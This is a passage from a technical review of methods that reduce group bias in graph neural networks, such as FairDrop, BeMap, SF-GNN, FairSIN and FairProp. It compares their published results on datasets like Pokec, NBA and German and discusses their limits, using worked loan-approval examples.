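| Amazon Computer | 22.9 | 23.6 | 96.1 | 94.0 |

They conclude that diffusion models consistently amplify bias. The increases of 8 points or more on the two citation networks support this, but the increases on the Amazon networks are under 1 point. In another of their experiments, the gap varied by about that much between random splits of the original data. The groups are also categories of articles and products, not people. A high gap on Cora means the model mostly predicts citations within a field, which may be what a user wants. When they added a penalty for unequal links to a diffusion model, the gap on Cora fell to 12.9 points, with little loss in how well the predictor ranked links.

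Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating topology biases in Graph Diffusion via Counterfactual Intervention*, tested another diffusion model on networks of people and on the German dataset. They also write that such models often amplify bias, but their results are mixed. The table compares parity gaps in node classification, with groups based on race in NBA and on gender in the other networks. In contrastive learning, a model first learns representations without labels, by distinguishing similar pairs of nodes from dissimilar ones.

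| Training method | Network | Original graph | Artificial graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | NBA | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| GCN | Pokec-n | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| GCN | Pokec-z | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Contrastive learning | NBA | 9.6 | 22.8 |
| Contrastive learning | Pokec-z | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Contrastive learning | German | 18.8 | 5.9 |

The gap fell in four of the six comparisons. It more than doubled on NBA with contrastive learning but fell by more than two thirds on German. In link prediction, the artificial graphs had smaller parity gaps on both networks tested, NBA and German.

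Their own generator, FairGDiff, estimates whether two people would still be linked if they belonged to different groups instead of the same one, or the reverse. For a same-group pair, it looks for the cross-group pair with the most similar other features, and vice versa. It uses these matches to estimate a counterfactual graph, then trains on the real and counterfactual graphs together. GCNs trained on its output had parity gaps of 1.6 to 1.9 points on NBA and the two Pokec networks. On NBA, accuracy was 68%, compared with 72% for the original graph.

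Wang and colleagues check the edges directly by dividing the probability that a same-group pair is unlinked by the probability that a cross-group pair is unlinked. A ratio of 1 is supposed to mean no homophily. FairGDiff moved the ratio from 0.930 to 0.987 on NBA, but on both Pokec networks it was 1.000 before and after. Nearly all pairs are unlinked in a network as sparse as Pokec, so the ratio would round to at least 0.999 even if every friendship were between users of the same gender. The corresponding ratio for linked pairs does not have this problem. Neither comparison includes the ordinary diffusion model, so they do not show whether that model copied the homophily of the original graphs or strengthened it.

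## Reducing the spread by changing the edges

A GNN spreads group information only along the edges it averages over, so one way to reduce the spread is to change those edges. The methods below change them in different ways and to very different degrees.

### Three rules applied to one neighbourhood

Suppose a loan applicant has ten friends, eight of the same gender and two of the other.

*FairDrop* (Spinelli, Scardapane and colleagues, 2021) removes edges at random, dropping same-group edges more often than cross-group ones. It draws a new copy of the graph for every training epoch, keeping each cross-group edge with probability $\tfrac12+\delta$ and each same-group edge with probability $\tfrac12-\delta$. At $\delta = 0$ it drops half of all edges on average, regardless of group, and at $\delta = \tfrac12$ it removes every same-group edge and no others. The main tests use $\delta = 0.25$,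 which leaves the applicant with an average of 2 same-gender friends and 1.5 others.

As with GraphSAGE's sampling, some of FairDrop's benefit comes from averaging over fewer friends, and much of the benefit can be lost if the finished model uses the full graph. In the earlier example with 15 friends and $h = 0.95$, dropping half the edges uniformly at random lowers the accuracy of the best guess of gender from 82% to about 75%, and FairDrop at $\delta = 0.25$ lowers it to about 67%.

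BeMap, the method of Lin and colleagues, samples a balanced neighbourhood for each node in every epoch. Each node counts as a member of its own neighbourhood, so the applicant's neighbourhood starts with nine people of the applicant's gender and two of the other. BeMap keeps the applicant, one same-gender friend and both cross-gender friends. The average then covers two people of each gender, and its expected value no longer depends on the applicant's gender. It is also noisier, because it covers four incomes instead of eleven.

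The choice of the one same-gender friend is not uniform. BeMap gives each neighbour *j* the score

$$\text{balance}_j = \frac{1}{|n_0-n_1|+1}$$

where $n_0$ and $n_1$ count the people from each group within two steps of *j* (for a two-layer network). The chance of drawing a neighbour is proportional to this score. If one of the eight friends has equal numbers of men and women nearby and the other seven each have a surplus of nine, the scores are 1 and 0.1. BeMap then picks the first friend 59% of the time and each of the others 6% of the time.

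*Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* proposes a more selective rule, SF-GNN. It flags an edge if both ends belong to the same group and the edge either touches a hub (a node whose degree reaches a chosen quantile) or is part of a triangle. In each message-passing step, a flagged edge gets weight 0 with probability $p$ and a reduced weight $\gamma$ otherwise, while all other edges keep weight 1. With $p = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.8$, a flagged edge has an average weight of 0.64.

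The table compares the three rules for this applicant, assuming that SF-GNN flags all eight same-gender edges.

| Rule | Same-gender friends, average weight | Other friends, average weight | Same-gender share, counting the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 8 | 2 | 82% |
| SF-GNN | 5.1 | 2 | 75% |
| FairDrop | 2 | 1.5 | 67% |
| BeMap | 1 | 2 | 50% |

### Results for FairDrop

Spinelli and colleagues tested link prediction on citation networks, where the groups are article categories. They compared FairDrop with the full graph and with random edge dropping at the same base rate. AUC and the dyadic parity gap are in percentage points.

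| Network and model | AUC, full graph | AUC, FairDrop | Gap, full graph | Gap, random dropping | Gap, FairDrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 88.0 | 90.1 | 53.5 | 56.4 | 52.9 |
| Cora, GAT | 88.3 | 87.8 | 54.9 | 53.7 | 48.9 |
| Citeseer, GCN | 86.7 | 88.4 | 42.6 | 44.9 | 42.6 |
| Citeseer, GAT | 85.6 | 87.1 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 42.9 |

The method reduces accuracy only slightly, but it also changes the gap only slightly in three of the four rows. On PubMed, a third citation network, the gap fell by 1 point for the GCN and 5 for GAT. FairAdj, which learns a new set of edge weights, reduced the GCN's gap on Cora much further, to 32 points, but with an AUC of only 79%. Strengthening FairDrop also has a drawback, because Spinelli and colleagues found that AUC on Citeseer drops substantially when $\delta$ is too high.

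FairDrop hid groups better than FairWalk, a rival method. On a network of co-authors from five continents, a neural-network probe recovered an author's continent with 34% balanced accuracy with FairDrop and 74% with FairWalk, where chance is 20%. FairDrop also had lower link-prediction accuracy, at 88% against 94%.

For node classification, Lin and colleagues found that FairDrop's parity gap was slightly larger than a plain GCN's on Pokec-z (9.5 points against 8.9) and NBA (5.4 against 4.0), and its accuracy was lower on both. On Bail, the gap fell from 8.5 to 6.8 points and accuracy rose from 85.9% to 91.8%, even though Bail has almost no sensitive homophily for FairDrop to remove, while Pokec-z has a great deal. The improvement on Bail may therefore come from the randomness in training, which can prevent overfitting, rather than from removing same-group edges more often.

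### Results for BeMap

BeMap's best result is on Pokec-z, where the parity gap nearly disappears and accuracy falls by 1.7 points. The table shows results for the version with row normalisation.

| Dataset | Accuracy, GCN | Accuracy, BeMap | Parity gap, GCN | Parity gap, BeMap | Opportunity gap, GCN | Opportunity gap, BeMap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 70.6 | 68.9 | 8.9 | 0.7 | 7.8 | 1.6 |
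| Pokec-n | 68.4 | 68.4 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 9.6 | 6.1 |
| NBA | 72.2 | 67.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 13.1 | 4.1 |

Pokec-n comes from the same social network and is about as homophilous, but its parity gap fell by only 1.2 points, which is less than the variation between runs. On NBA, the opportunity gap shrank a lot, but the parity gap hardly changed and accuracy fell by more than 4 points. Lin and colleagues also report that BeMap reduced the parity gap by 66% on Bail and 41% on Credit.

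Much of the gain on Pokec-z depends on which neighbours BeMap draws. When Lin and colleagues gave every neighbour an equal chance of being drawn, the gap was 5.0 points and accuracy was 69.7%. When they used the balance score instead, with the same symmetric normalisation, the gap was 1.5 points and accuracy was 68.9%. On NBA, the balance score lowered the opportunity gap from 12.0 to 3.8 points, but also lowered accuracy from 72.7% to 65.4%.

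### Results for SF-GNN

SF-GNN combines its filter with a training penalty on the difference between the groups' average scores. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* reports versions without the filter, without the penalty, and with a filter on the same number of randomly chosen edges, to separate the effects of the filter and the penalty. Each cell gives accuracy followed by the parity gap. Income is a graph of census records, with race as the sensitive attribute.

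| Dataset | GCN | SF-GNN | No filter | Random filter | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 62.5 / 9.5 | 72.2 / 2.3 | 72.1 / 9.2 | 72.0 / 7.4 | 70.4 / 6.5 |
| German | 65.1 / 6.5 | 70.6 / 3.1 | 70.2 / 1.7 | 70.4 / 2.1 | 71.3 / 4.5 |
| Credit | 66.0 / 3.5 | 72.5 / 1.5 | 71.2 / 1.1 | 72.0 / 1.2 | 71.3 / 8.9 |
| Income | 63.8 / 14.7 | 74.6 / 3.4 | 73.6 / 2.9 | 74.4 / 3.3 | 76.3 / 21.8 |
| Pokec-n | 84.9 / 1.6 | 91.3 / 1.1 | 91.0 / 1.4 | 91.3 / 1.1 | 91.5 / 0.6 |

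SF-GNN is more accurate than the GCN and has a smaller parity gap on all five datasets, though its opportunity gap is larger on German and Pokec-n. Most of the ablation results don't support the paper's explanation that targeted filtering produces these gains. Accuracy is almost as high without the filter, so the improvement over the GCN must come from other parts of the model. On Credit and Income, the penalty accounts for nearly all of the reduction in the gap. A random filter does as well as the targeted one or slightly better on every dataset except NBA, where the test set has only about 100 players.

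The rule may not be selective enough. The hub quantile in the tests was between 0.4 and 0.6, so roughly half of all nodes count as hubs. If edges were random, at least 75% of them would touch a hub, and the triangle condition adds more. SF-GNN therefore probably flags most same-group edges.

Tuning also matters more than the choice of edges. On German, one setting with a lower probability of dropping edges was fairer than any version in the table, with a gap of 0.6 points and an accuracy of 70.4%.

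### Editing features and edges together

*EDITS* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2021) changes the data before training, so any GNN can use the result. It tries to shrink the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' distributions of each feature, both as recorded and after several rounds of neighbour averaging. It multiplies each feature by a learned weight between 0 and 1 and removes the features with the lowest weights. It also treats every possible edge as an adjustable number, then adds or deletes the edges whose numbers changed most. Penalties keep the new data close to the original.

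A synthetic example in the same paper shows why correcting the features alone may not be enough. Men and women start with the same distribution of features, but the men with the highest feature values form one community, the women with the lowest form another, and everyone else mixes. If the feature is income and each separate community contains a fifth of its gender, thorough averaging leaves the men in the first community 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, the women in the second 1.4 below it, and everyone else near the mean. The best achievable accuracy in guessing gender from income then rises from 50% to 60%.

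The original tests of EDITS and later tests by Lin and colleagues gave conflicting results about how well it works. Both sets of tests used a GCN. The arrows run from the original data to the edited data.

| Dataset | AUC, original tests | Parity gap, original tests | AUC, later tests | Parity gap, later tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 67.8 → 67.4 | 5.7 → 2.7 | 76.4 → 73.1 | 8.9 → 10.4 |
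| Pokec-n | 63.2 → 61.8 | 3.4 → 0.9 | 73.4 → 70.4 | 6.8 → 4.3 |
| Bail | 86.9 → 86.0 | 7.9 → 5.4 | 88.7 → 86.8 | 8.5 → 7.6 |
| Credit | 73.6 → 70.2 | 12.9 → 9.1 | 73.8 → 73.5 | 17.9 → 13.3 |
| German | 74.5 → 71.0 | 43.1 → 2.0 | – | – |
| NBA | – | – | 78.5 → 69.9 | 4.0 → 18.2 |

In the later tests, EDITS increased the gap on Pokec-z and more than quadrupled it on NBA. The large improvement on German also needs caution, because the edited data may have led the GCN to approve nearly everyone, which leaves little room for a gap. The F1 score after editing was 82.4%, the same score a bank would get by approving every client, since 70% of them are good risks.

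EDITS is also hard to run on large graphs. In Dong and colleagues' later benchmark, it ran out of memory on four of seven datasets and had mixed results on the other three. It probably ran out of memory because the number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. The table of possible edges for the full Pokec-z has 4.6 billion entries.

Another editing method, *FairEdit* (2022), greedily edits the graph, choosing edits by their estimated effect. It beat standard training on Bail with every architecture tested, but on German and Credit its results varied with the architecture. It also ran out of memory on four of the seven datasets in the benchmark.

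### People with no neighbours in the other group

Removing edges cannot balance a neighbourhood that contains only one group. In that case, BeMap keeps a quarter of the neighbours or four, whichever is more. For someone with 20 same-gender friends, the average then covers six people instead of 21, including themselves. In the loan example, this lowers the accuracy of the best guess of gender from 87% to 73%, still well above the 60% from income alone. If someone in such a neighbourhood has four or fewer friends, BeMap removes none of their edges and so gives them no protection.

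This is the usual situation in Pokec-z, where most users have no neighbour from the other region. The version that Lin and colleagues used averages only 6.4 neighbours per person, so for many users the fallback removes just two or three edges. Yet the parity gap fell by more than 90%, which is surprising. The balance score probably helps because it favours neighbours who are connected to people from the other region, so the second layer can bring in information that the first cannot reach.

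The alternative is to add edges. In *Graph Learning with Localized Neighborhood Fairness*, Chen, Rossi and colleagues (2022) report that about 90% of neighbourhoods in Cora contain a single group. Their strictest rule keeps every existing neighbour and adds members of the other groups until each group is as common as the largest. The applicant with eight friends of the same gender and two of the other would gain six more of the other gender. For link prediction, they choose the new neighbours from friends of friends, preferring those who share many neighbours with the node.

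Adding edges can hide group membership, but someone with 15 same-gender friends would gain 15 neighbours they may never have met, who would account for nearly half of the average. If the bank chose these neighbours at random, their incomes would not help predict whether the applicant repays loans.

### When the label follows the same edges

The Sport graph is a hard case because its edges follow both race and the label, which is the player's sport. The next table shows FairDrop's estimated effect on a player with 20 neighbours, based on the edge shares given earlier. The last two columns give $R$, the factor by which averaging strengthens a clue, for a feature that follows sport and for one that follows race.

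| Setting | Edges kept | Kept edges within one sport | Clue to sport | Clue to race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full graph | 100% | 95% | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| $\delta = 0.25$ | 34% | 90% | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| $\delta = 0.5$ | 17% | 77% | 1.4 | −1.2 |

The moderate setting removes the amplification of race and keeps about half of the benefit for predicting sport. The strongest setting keeps less of that benefit and leaves each node with neighbours only of the other race, so the node's race can still be inferred from the neighbour average. Even the moderate setting would not produce a small parity gap, because the labels differ so much by race.

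Some structural differences have little to do with same-group edges. If men have more friends than women, dropping edges at the same rates for both groups does not remove that difference. Marey and colleagues compared fair link predictors on artificial co-authorship networks, where they identified long distances between groups as the main source of bias. FairAdj changed the edge weights and lost accuracy unnecessarily. DeBayes, which left the graph unchanged and corrected for differences in degree, improved both the parity and opportunity gaps.

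### Group data and uneven costs

All of these methods need to know which group people belong to, although SF-GNN needs this only during training. A bank may be unable to collect that information or forbidden from doing so, which is one reason researchers are interested in methods that learn without it. Guessing the groups is risky in a homophilous network. Suppose 95% of edges join people of the same group and the bank gets 10% of memberships wrong at random. About 21% of edges then appear to cross between groups, but four out of five of those join people of the same group. BeMap would therefore balance many neighbourhoods with people from the wrong group.

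Protecting several attributes at once is also difficult. Spinelli and colleagues suggest alternating between them from epoch to epoch, but acknowledge that this may not be the best solution. At $\delta = 0.25$, an edge between two women of different ages would survive a quarter of the time in gender epochs and three quarters of the time in age epochs, which averages to half the time, the same as with unbiased dropping.

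Editing edges can also make the averages noisier for one group than for the other. Suppose 20% of people belong to a minority, everyone has 15 friends, and each minority member has five friends in the majority. Majority members then have only 1.25 minority friends on average. BeMap averages over ten people for a minority member but only two for a majority member with one minority friend, which makes the majority member's average more than twice as noisy.

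As in the earlier example of unequal spreads, the difference in noise can create a new gap. If everyone were like these two people, a bank that approved only people more than half a standard deviation above the mean would approve 24% of the majority and 6% of the minority. The published tests of BeMap, FairDrop and SF-GNN give accuracy only for all groups combined, so it is unclear how large this effect is in real networks.

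### The same lever in reverse

If removing same-group edges can make predictions fairer, adding them can make predictions less fair. On an open platform, where anyone can create accounts and links, outsiders can influence a model this way even if the people affected change nothing about themselves. In the loan example, if everyone started at the break-even point (nine same-gender friends out of 15) and gained five more same-gender links, the best guess of gender would go from 60% to 69% accurate.

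The altered version of Bail gives a rough idea of the effect on predictions. Its extra same-race edges raised the GCN's parity gap by 2.6 points, so changing edges alone can widen a gap. But the designers changed tens of thousands of edges and knew everyone's race and outcome, which an outside attacker usually would not know, so we can't infer from this result how much damage a few false accounts could do.

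An operator can look for such changes by tracking the adjusted homophily of newly added edges. The operator can also compare the model's gaps with and without those edges before using them in decisions.

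## Reducing the spread by changing features or the aggregation step

A model can also keep every edge and correct the numbers that pass along the edges. FairSIN corrects them mainly before averaging, while FMP, GMMD and FairProp correct them during averaging.

### FairSIN: adding features from the other group

*FairSIN* adds features from neighbours in the other group to cancel the group signal. In the loan example, men's incomes average $+m$ and women's $-m$. If we add $\delta$ times the average income of a man's female friends to his own income, its expected value changes from $m$ to $(1-\delta)m$. At $\delta = 1$, men and women have the same expected income.

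The simplest version, FairSIN-G, raises the weight of every cross-group edge from 1 to $1+\delta$. An applicant with eight friends of the same gender and two of the other would need $\delta = 3.5$ to balance the genders. The two friends would then have a total weight of 9, equal to that of the other eight plus the applicant. This version does nothing for people without cross-group neighbours, who make up 63% of users in Pokec-z and 69% in Pokec-n.

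FairSIN-F covers these people with an estimate. It trains a small MLP to predict the average features of a person's cross-group neighbours from the person's own features. The MLP learns from people who have such neighbours, and the method then applies it to everyone:

$$\tilde x_i = x_i + \delta\,\mathrm{MLP}(x_i)$$

The estimate can be much closer to zero than the real average. In the loan example, the MLP's input includes income but not gender, so its best prediction is a value near zero, between the average for women and the average for men. At $\delta = 1$, the correction narrows the gap between the mean incomes by only about 6%. It also keeps incomes in the same order, so the best guess of gender from income is still right 60% of the time. If income identified gender 97.7% of the time, the correction would narrow the gap by about 95%. FairSIN-F therefore probably helps least with weak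 clues, which averaging amplifies most.

The tuning results fit this account. *FairSIN* warns that too large a $\delta$ can leak group membership in the opposite direction, and the formula implies that $\delta = 10$ would reverse the original difference and make it nine times as large. However, fairness kept improving on both Pokec samples as $\delta$ rose to 10. The paper attributes this to nodes having few cross-group neighbours, but a weak estimate would have the same effect.

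The full method applies the correction in every layer and adds an adversary, a second network trained to predict the group from the final representations while the GNN is trained to prevent this. The table gives a GCN's accuracy, then its parity gap. The sensitive attribute is race on Bail and region on Pokec.

| Version | Bail | Pokec-n | Pokec-z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 87.6 / 6.9 | 68.6 / 3.8 | 66.8 / 4.0 |
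| FairSIN-G | 85.6 / 6.6 | 68.2 / 2.6 | 65.7 / 3.5 |
| FairSIN-F | 87.6 / 5.5 | 68.0 / 1.2 | 66.4 / 2.5 |
| Adversary only | 87.3 / 5.9 | 68.4 / 2.5 | 65.9 / 2.0 |
| Correction in every layer, no adversary | 87.4 / 5.7 | 68.7 / 2.2 | 66.4 / 2.7 |
| Full FairSIN | 87.7 / 4.6 | 69.3 / 0.6 | 67.8 / 1.5 |

The full method has the smallest gap on all three datasets and loses no accuracy. The results only partly support *FairSIN*'s claim that the correction is the most important part of the design. Across three architectures and three datasets, the correction alone left a smaller gap than the adversary alone in six of nine comparisons. Correcting every layer did better than correcting the input features once, but only when the adversary was present.

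### FMP: a fairness term in the smoothing problem

Averaging over neighbours is a way of solving an optimisation problem. Each round of APPNP, for example, is a step towards representations that differ little across edges but stay close to their starting values. FMP, the method of Jiang and colleagues, adds a fairness term to this problem:

$$\min_F\ \frac{\lambda_s}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(F^\top \tilde L F) + \frac12\lVert F-X\rVert^2 + \lambda_f\,\lVert \bar p_1-\bar p_0\rVert_1$$

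The first term measures differences across edges, and the second measures the distance from the starting representations $X$. In the third term, $\bar p_g$ contains the average predicted probability of each class in group $g$. $\lambda_s$ and $\lambda_f$ set the weights on smoothness and fairness.

Each round of FMP starts with APPNP's usual averaging. FMP then measures the difference between the two groups' average probabilities and adds it to a running total, which it caps at $\lambda_f$. It uses this total to shift the groups' representations in opposite directions. If men's average approval score is 0.6 and women's is 0.5, the shift lowers men's scores and raises women's. Scores near 0.5 change most.

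The fairness term covers average scores, which can be almost equal even when decisions are not, as in the earlier example with tight clusters.

In tests by Jiang and colleagues with region as the sensitive attribute, the parity gap on Pokec-z was 3.9 points for APPNP and 0.8 for FMP. On Pokec-n, it was 2.0 points for APPNP and 0.7 for FMP. FMP was also more accurate than APPNP on both datasets. On NBA, FMP had the smallest gap of the six models tested, but that gap was still 18.9 points.

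### GMMD: comparing whole distributions

Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks*, use a fairness term that compares the groups' whole distributions. Their method, GMMD, measures the similarity of two nodes as

$$k_{ij} = e^{-\alpha\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}$$

The term adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

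To reduce this term, each round adds a correction to the usual averaging. For node $i$, the correction is proportional to

$$\sum_j P_{ij}\,(h_j-h_i)$$

where $P_{ij}$ is $k_{ij}/(N_0N_1)$ if the two nodes belong to different groups and $-k_{ij}/N_g^2$ if both belong to group $g$. $N_0$ and $N_1$ are the group sizes. A man's representation therefore moves towards those of similar women and away from those of similar men.

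The sum runs over every node in the network, linked or not, so the correction also applies to people with no neighbours from another group. But calculating it directly requires a lot of computation on the full Pokec-z, which has 2.3 billion pairs of users. Zhu and colleagues also propose a simpler and more efficient variant, GMMD-S.

The setting $\alpha$ has to suit the scale of the representations. At $\alpha = 1$, the similarity is 0.37 for nodes at a distance of 1 and about 0.0001 for nodes at a distance of 3. If men and women form two distant clusters, the clusters hardly attract each other, even though this is when correction is most needed.

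Zhu and colleagues report that GMMD makes several kinds of GNN much fairer while keeping accuracy high. Their theorem adds little support. It bounds the distance between the groups' mean representations after two rounds, but only one factor in the bound depends on the final similarities, and it can fall from 3 by at most $1/N_0+1/N_1$, or 0.002 with 1,000 people in each group. The bound is also at least about ten times the distance between the groups' original feature means, so it would hold even if the groups moved much further apart.

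### FairProp: moving every group to the common mean

FairProp, the method of Kariotakis and Konar, makes a simpler correction. After every round of APPNP, it shifts each node by the difference between the overall mean and the mean of the node's group:

$$h_v^* = h_v + \bar h - \bar h_{S_k} \qquad \text{for every node } v \text{ in group } S_k$$

Here $\bar h$ is the mean over all nodes and $\bar h_{S_k}$ is the mean over group $k$. The result is the closest representation to the original that has equal group means, so this step is called a projection. It has no settings to tune and takes less computation than neighbour averaging.

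Take four people in a chain of friendships, A–B–C–D, where A and B are men and C and D are women. Suppose their representations are 9, 3, 1 and −1. The men's mean is 6, the women's is 0 and the overall mean is 3. The projection subtracts 3 from each man and adds 3 to each woman:

| Person | Before | Shift | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (man) | 9 | −3 | 6 |
| B (man) | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| C (woman) | 1 | +3 | 4 |
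| D (woman) | −1 | +3 | 2 |

Both groups now have a mean of 3, but the men are still further from it than the women.

The next table compares FairProp with APPNP and with two rival methods that Kariotakis and Konar reran. It lists accuracy and then the parity gap, averaged over 20 runs. The sensitive attribute on both Pokec samples is gender, not region. Recidivism is a graph of 6,172 defendants labelled by whether they reoffended. It is not the larger Bail graph.

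| Dataset | APPNP | FairProp | FMP | FairGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 80.9 / 3.5 | 80.8 / 0.4 | 81.2 / 3.5 | 79.9 / 2.9 |
| Recidivism | 67.1 / 18.4 | 66.8 / 3.5 | 69.8 / 19.1 | 54.0 / 10.8 |
| Pokec-z | 67.6 / 5.2 | 67.2 / 0.7 | 65.8 / 3.9 | 53.9 / 5.0 |
| Pokec-n | 67.7 / 6.6 | 67.3 / 0.2 | 65.3 / 1.7 | 52.8 / 4.4 |

FairProp's gap is between a fifth and a thirty-third of APPNP's, and its accuracy is at most 0.4 points lower. The two models differ only in the projection, so this is strong evidence that the projection reduces the gap. None of the other 14 fairness methods in the comparison had a smaller gap on any dataset, although one tied with FairProp on Credit. The comparison does not include the opportunity gap, so it is unclear whether FairProp also treats people with positive labels more equally.

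Requiring equal means can hurt performance more in other tasks. When the model predicted credit scores on German, the average error rose from 0.404 to 0.481. With a relaxed version that allows a small difference between the means, the error was 0.448. In link prediction on PubMed, the dyadic parity gap fell from 8.1 to 0.3 points and AUC fell from 95.7% to 94.2%. The groups in that test were odd-numbered and even-numbered topics, so the result is weak evidence about links between people.

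FMP's results did not transfer well to Credit and Recidivism, where its gap was no smaller than APPNP's. Kariotakis and Konar point out that FMP is sensitive to its settings and is not guaranteed to reach the best solution, because its fairness term is not convex. Poor settings could therefore explain the result.

### Projecting once or after every round

A single projection after the last round would also make the means equal, but projecting after every round lets the correction spread through the network.

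Suppose the four values above (9, 3, 1 and −1) are the final output of an ordinary APPNP with $g = 0.1$. A single projection shifts everyone by 3. If the model instead projects after every round, the final shifts are 3.6 for A and D and 2.4 for B and C. B's shift is smaller because part of C's upward correction reaches him through their friendship and offsets some of his downward correction. The results are 5.4, 0.6, 3.4 and 2.6. Both group means are still 3, but each person is closer to their group's mean than after a single projection.

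Kariotakis and Konar prove that repeated projection finds the best solution to APPNP's smoothing problem among those with equal group means. With a single projection, the method finds the best solution without that condition and then shifts all nodes in a group by the same amount, regardless of the edges.

They also object that a single projection places most of the burden on the smaller group. In a 90/10 network, it moves the minority by 90% of the gap and the majority by 10%. Repeated projection does not necessarily fix this, because the two versions give identical results when everyone has the same number of friends and all members of a group have the same mix of friends. Kariotakis and Konar illustrate the difference between the versions on a simulated graph of 280 nodes, but their comparisons on real data do not include a version that projects only once, so it is unknown how much of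 FairProp's success depends on repetition.

### What equal means leave behind

Two groups with equal means can still receive different decisions, as the earlier example of unequal spreads showed. The 3.5-point parity gap that remains on Recidivism must come from differences in the spread or shape of the two distributions.

Group membership may be easy to recover from the representations even when both groups receive positive decisions at the same rate. Suppose each representation is two numbers. Half of the men have (1, 1) and the other half (−1, −1), while half of the women have (1, −1) and the other half (−1, 1). Both group means are (0, 0). A bank that approves everyone whose first number is positive approves half of each gender, so the parity gap is zero. But the two numbers have the same sign for every man and opposite signs for every woman, so anyone who sees both numbers can identify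 every person's gender.

Linear probes miss differences between groups with equal means, so a probe like the one Lin and colleagues used would detect almost no leakage in FairProp's output, even if there were a lot. Detecting that leakage requires a non-linear probe. Kariotakis and Konar acknowledge that a classifier could still recover the group from differences in spread, but they measure only the gaps.

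They also tried to shrink the spread within each group by adding a penalty to the smoothing problem. In link prediction, the gap fell to zero only when the penalty was so strong that AUC collapsed. All the representations were then nearly identical, so the model had little to distinguish one pair of people from another.

### Training against an adversary

FairGNN, which Dai and Wang introduced in 2021, changes the training and not the averaging. Like full FairSIN, it trains the GNN against an adversary.

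In principle, this can remove more than a difference in means. A non-linear adversary could detect the pattern of signs in the two-number example, and the GNN would then have to change it. However, the method offers no guarantee, because an adversary can also fail when it is too weak or poorly trained. Training can also be unstable because the two networks have opposing objectives.

FairGNN's results vary widely between studies. On Pokec-z with region as the sensitive attribute, *FairSIN* reports that FairGNN reduced a GCN's parity gap from 4.0 to 1.9 points and raised accuracy slightly, to 67.7%. In Kariotakis and Konar's tests, with gender as the attribute, accuracy was only 53.9% and the parity gap was about the same as APPNP's. On Recidivism, FairGNN's accuracy varied by 10 points between runs. The different attributes may explain part of the difference, but such low accuracy suggests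 that training often failed.

### When group data are missing

All the methods described so far need group data for training. Zhu and colleagues developed Grad2Fair for cases where privacy rules, such as the European Union's, make that data unavailable.

Predicting the missing groups is risky, as it was for methods that edit edges, because errors quickly weaken the correction. Suppose a bank applies FairProp's projection once to two groups of equal size, and 10% of the recorded genders are wrong at random. The projection makes the recorded groups' means equal, but 36% of the gap between the true groups' means remains. If 30% are wrong, 84% of the gap remains.

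Grad2Fair avoids predicting groups. It relies on the observation that among people a model misclassifies, the gradients can differ by group. A gradient here measures how strongly the model's error responds to small changes in a person's features. The method has two stages:

1. It trains a first model, after a short warm-up, only on the half of the training nodes about which the model is most confident. This is meant to exaggerate the model's reliance on shortcuts, and with it the bias.
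2. It finds the people whom this model misclassifies and rescales the sizes of their gradients to a range from 0 to 1. It then trains a new model in which each of these people has the weight $1+\lambda\tilde k_u$, where $\tilde k_u$ is the rescaled size. Everyone else has a weight of 1.

The tests used values of $\lambda$ up to 20, so one person could count as much as 21 others. The hope is that the largest weights go mostly to people in the group that the first model served badly.

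With a GCN on Credit, Grad2Fair reduced the parity gap from 11.9 to 4.7 points and raised accuracy from 73.8% to 75.0%, but the gap varied by 4.6 points between runs. On Pokec-n, it reduced the gap from 2.8 to 0.9 points and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. It worked less well on Bail with GIN, which sums over neighbours, and the F1 score dropped sharply.

The results for Credit and Pokec-n come from a version without the first stage. Zhu and colleagues removed that stage because fairness improved without it in their tests. Measuring that improvement required group data, so a bank without such data could not have made the same choice.

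They also propose GradDist, a measure of bias that doesn't need group data. It is the distance between the two highest peaks in the distribution of gradients, as a share of the full range. On three families of synthetic graphs, its correlation with the amount of bias built into the graphs was between 0.87 and 0.90. It may work less well on real data. On Pokec-z, the gradients of the two regions overlapped completely, although the GCN had a parity gap of 8.2 points. Two peaks could also reflect some other difference between people, so GradDist cannot replace a check against actual group membership.

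### Group data at prediction time

Some methods need group data only during training, but others need it for every prediction. The table follows from the formulas and training procedures above.

| Method | Group data for training | Group data for predictions |
|---|---|---|
| FairSIN-G | yes | yes, for both ends of each edge |
| FairSIN-F and full FairSIN | yes | no |
| FMP, GMMD, FairProp | yes | yes, for everyone in the network |
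| FairGNN | yes, but only for some people | no |
| Grad2Fair | no | no |

For a bank, the requirement in the third row covers everyone in the network, because these methods compare whole groups in every round. Some of these people may never have applied for a loan or agreed to provide the information. The bank must also keep the data up to date, since each new member slightly changes the group means.

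These methods also use group membership directly in the decision. FairProp can give a man and a woman with identical incomes and friends different scores, because it shifts their scores in opposite directions. A lender may not be allowed to do this, even to make approval rates more equal. If the bank relies on applicants to report their own group, they also have a reason to misreport it. In the four-person example with a single projection, being recorded as a woman instead of a man raises an applicant's score by about 6 points before the group means adjust.

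FairSIN-F and FairGNN avoid these problems after training, but the bank still needs group data for a sample of people to check whether the gaps have returned.
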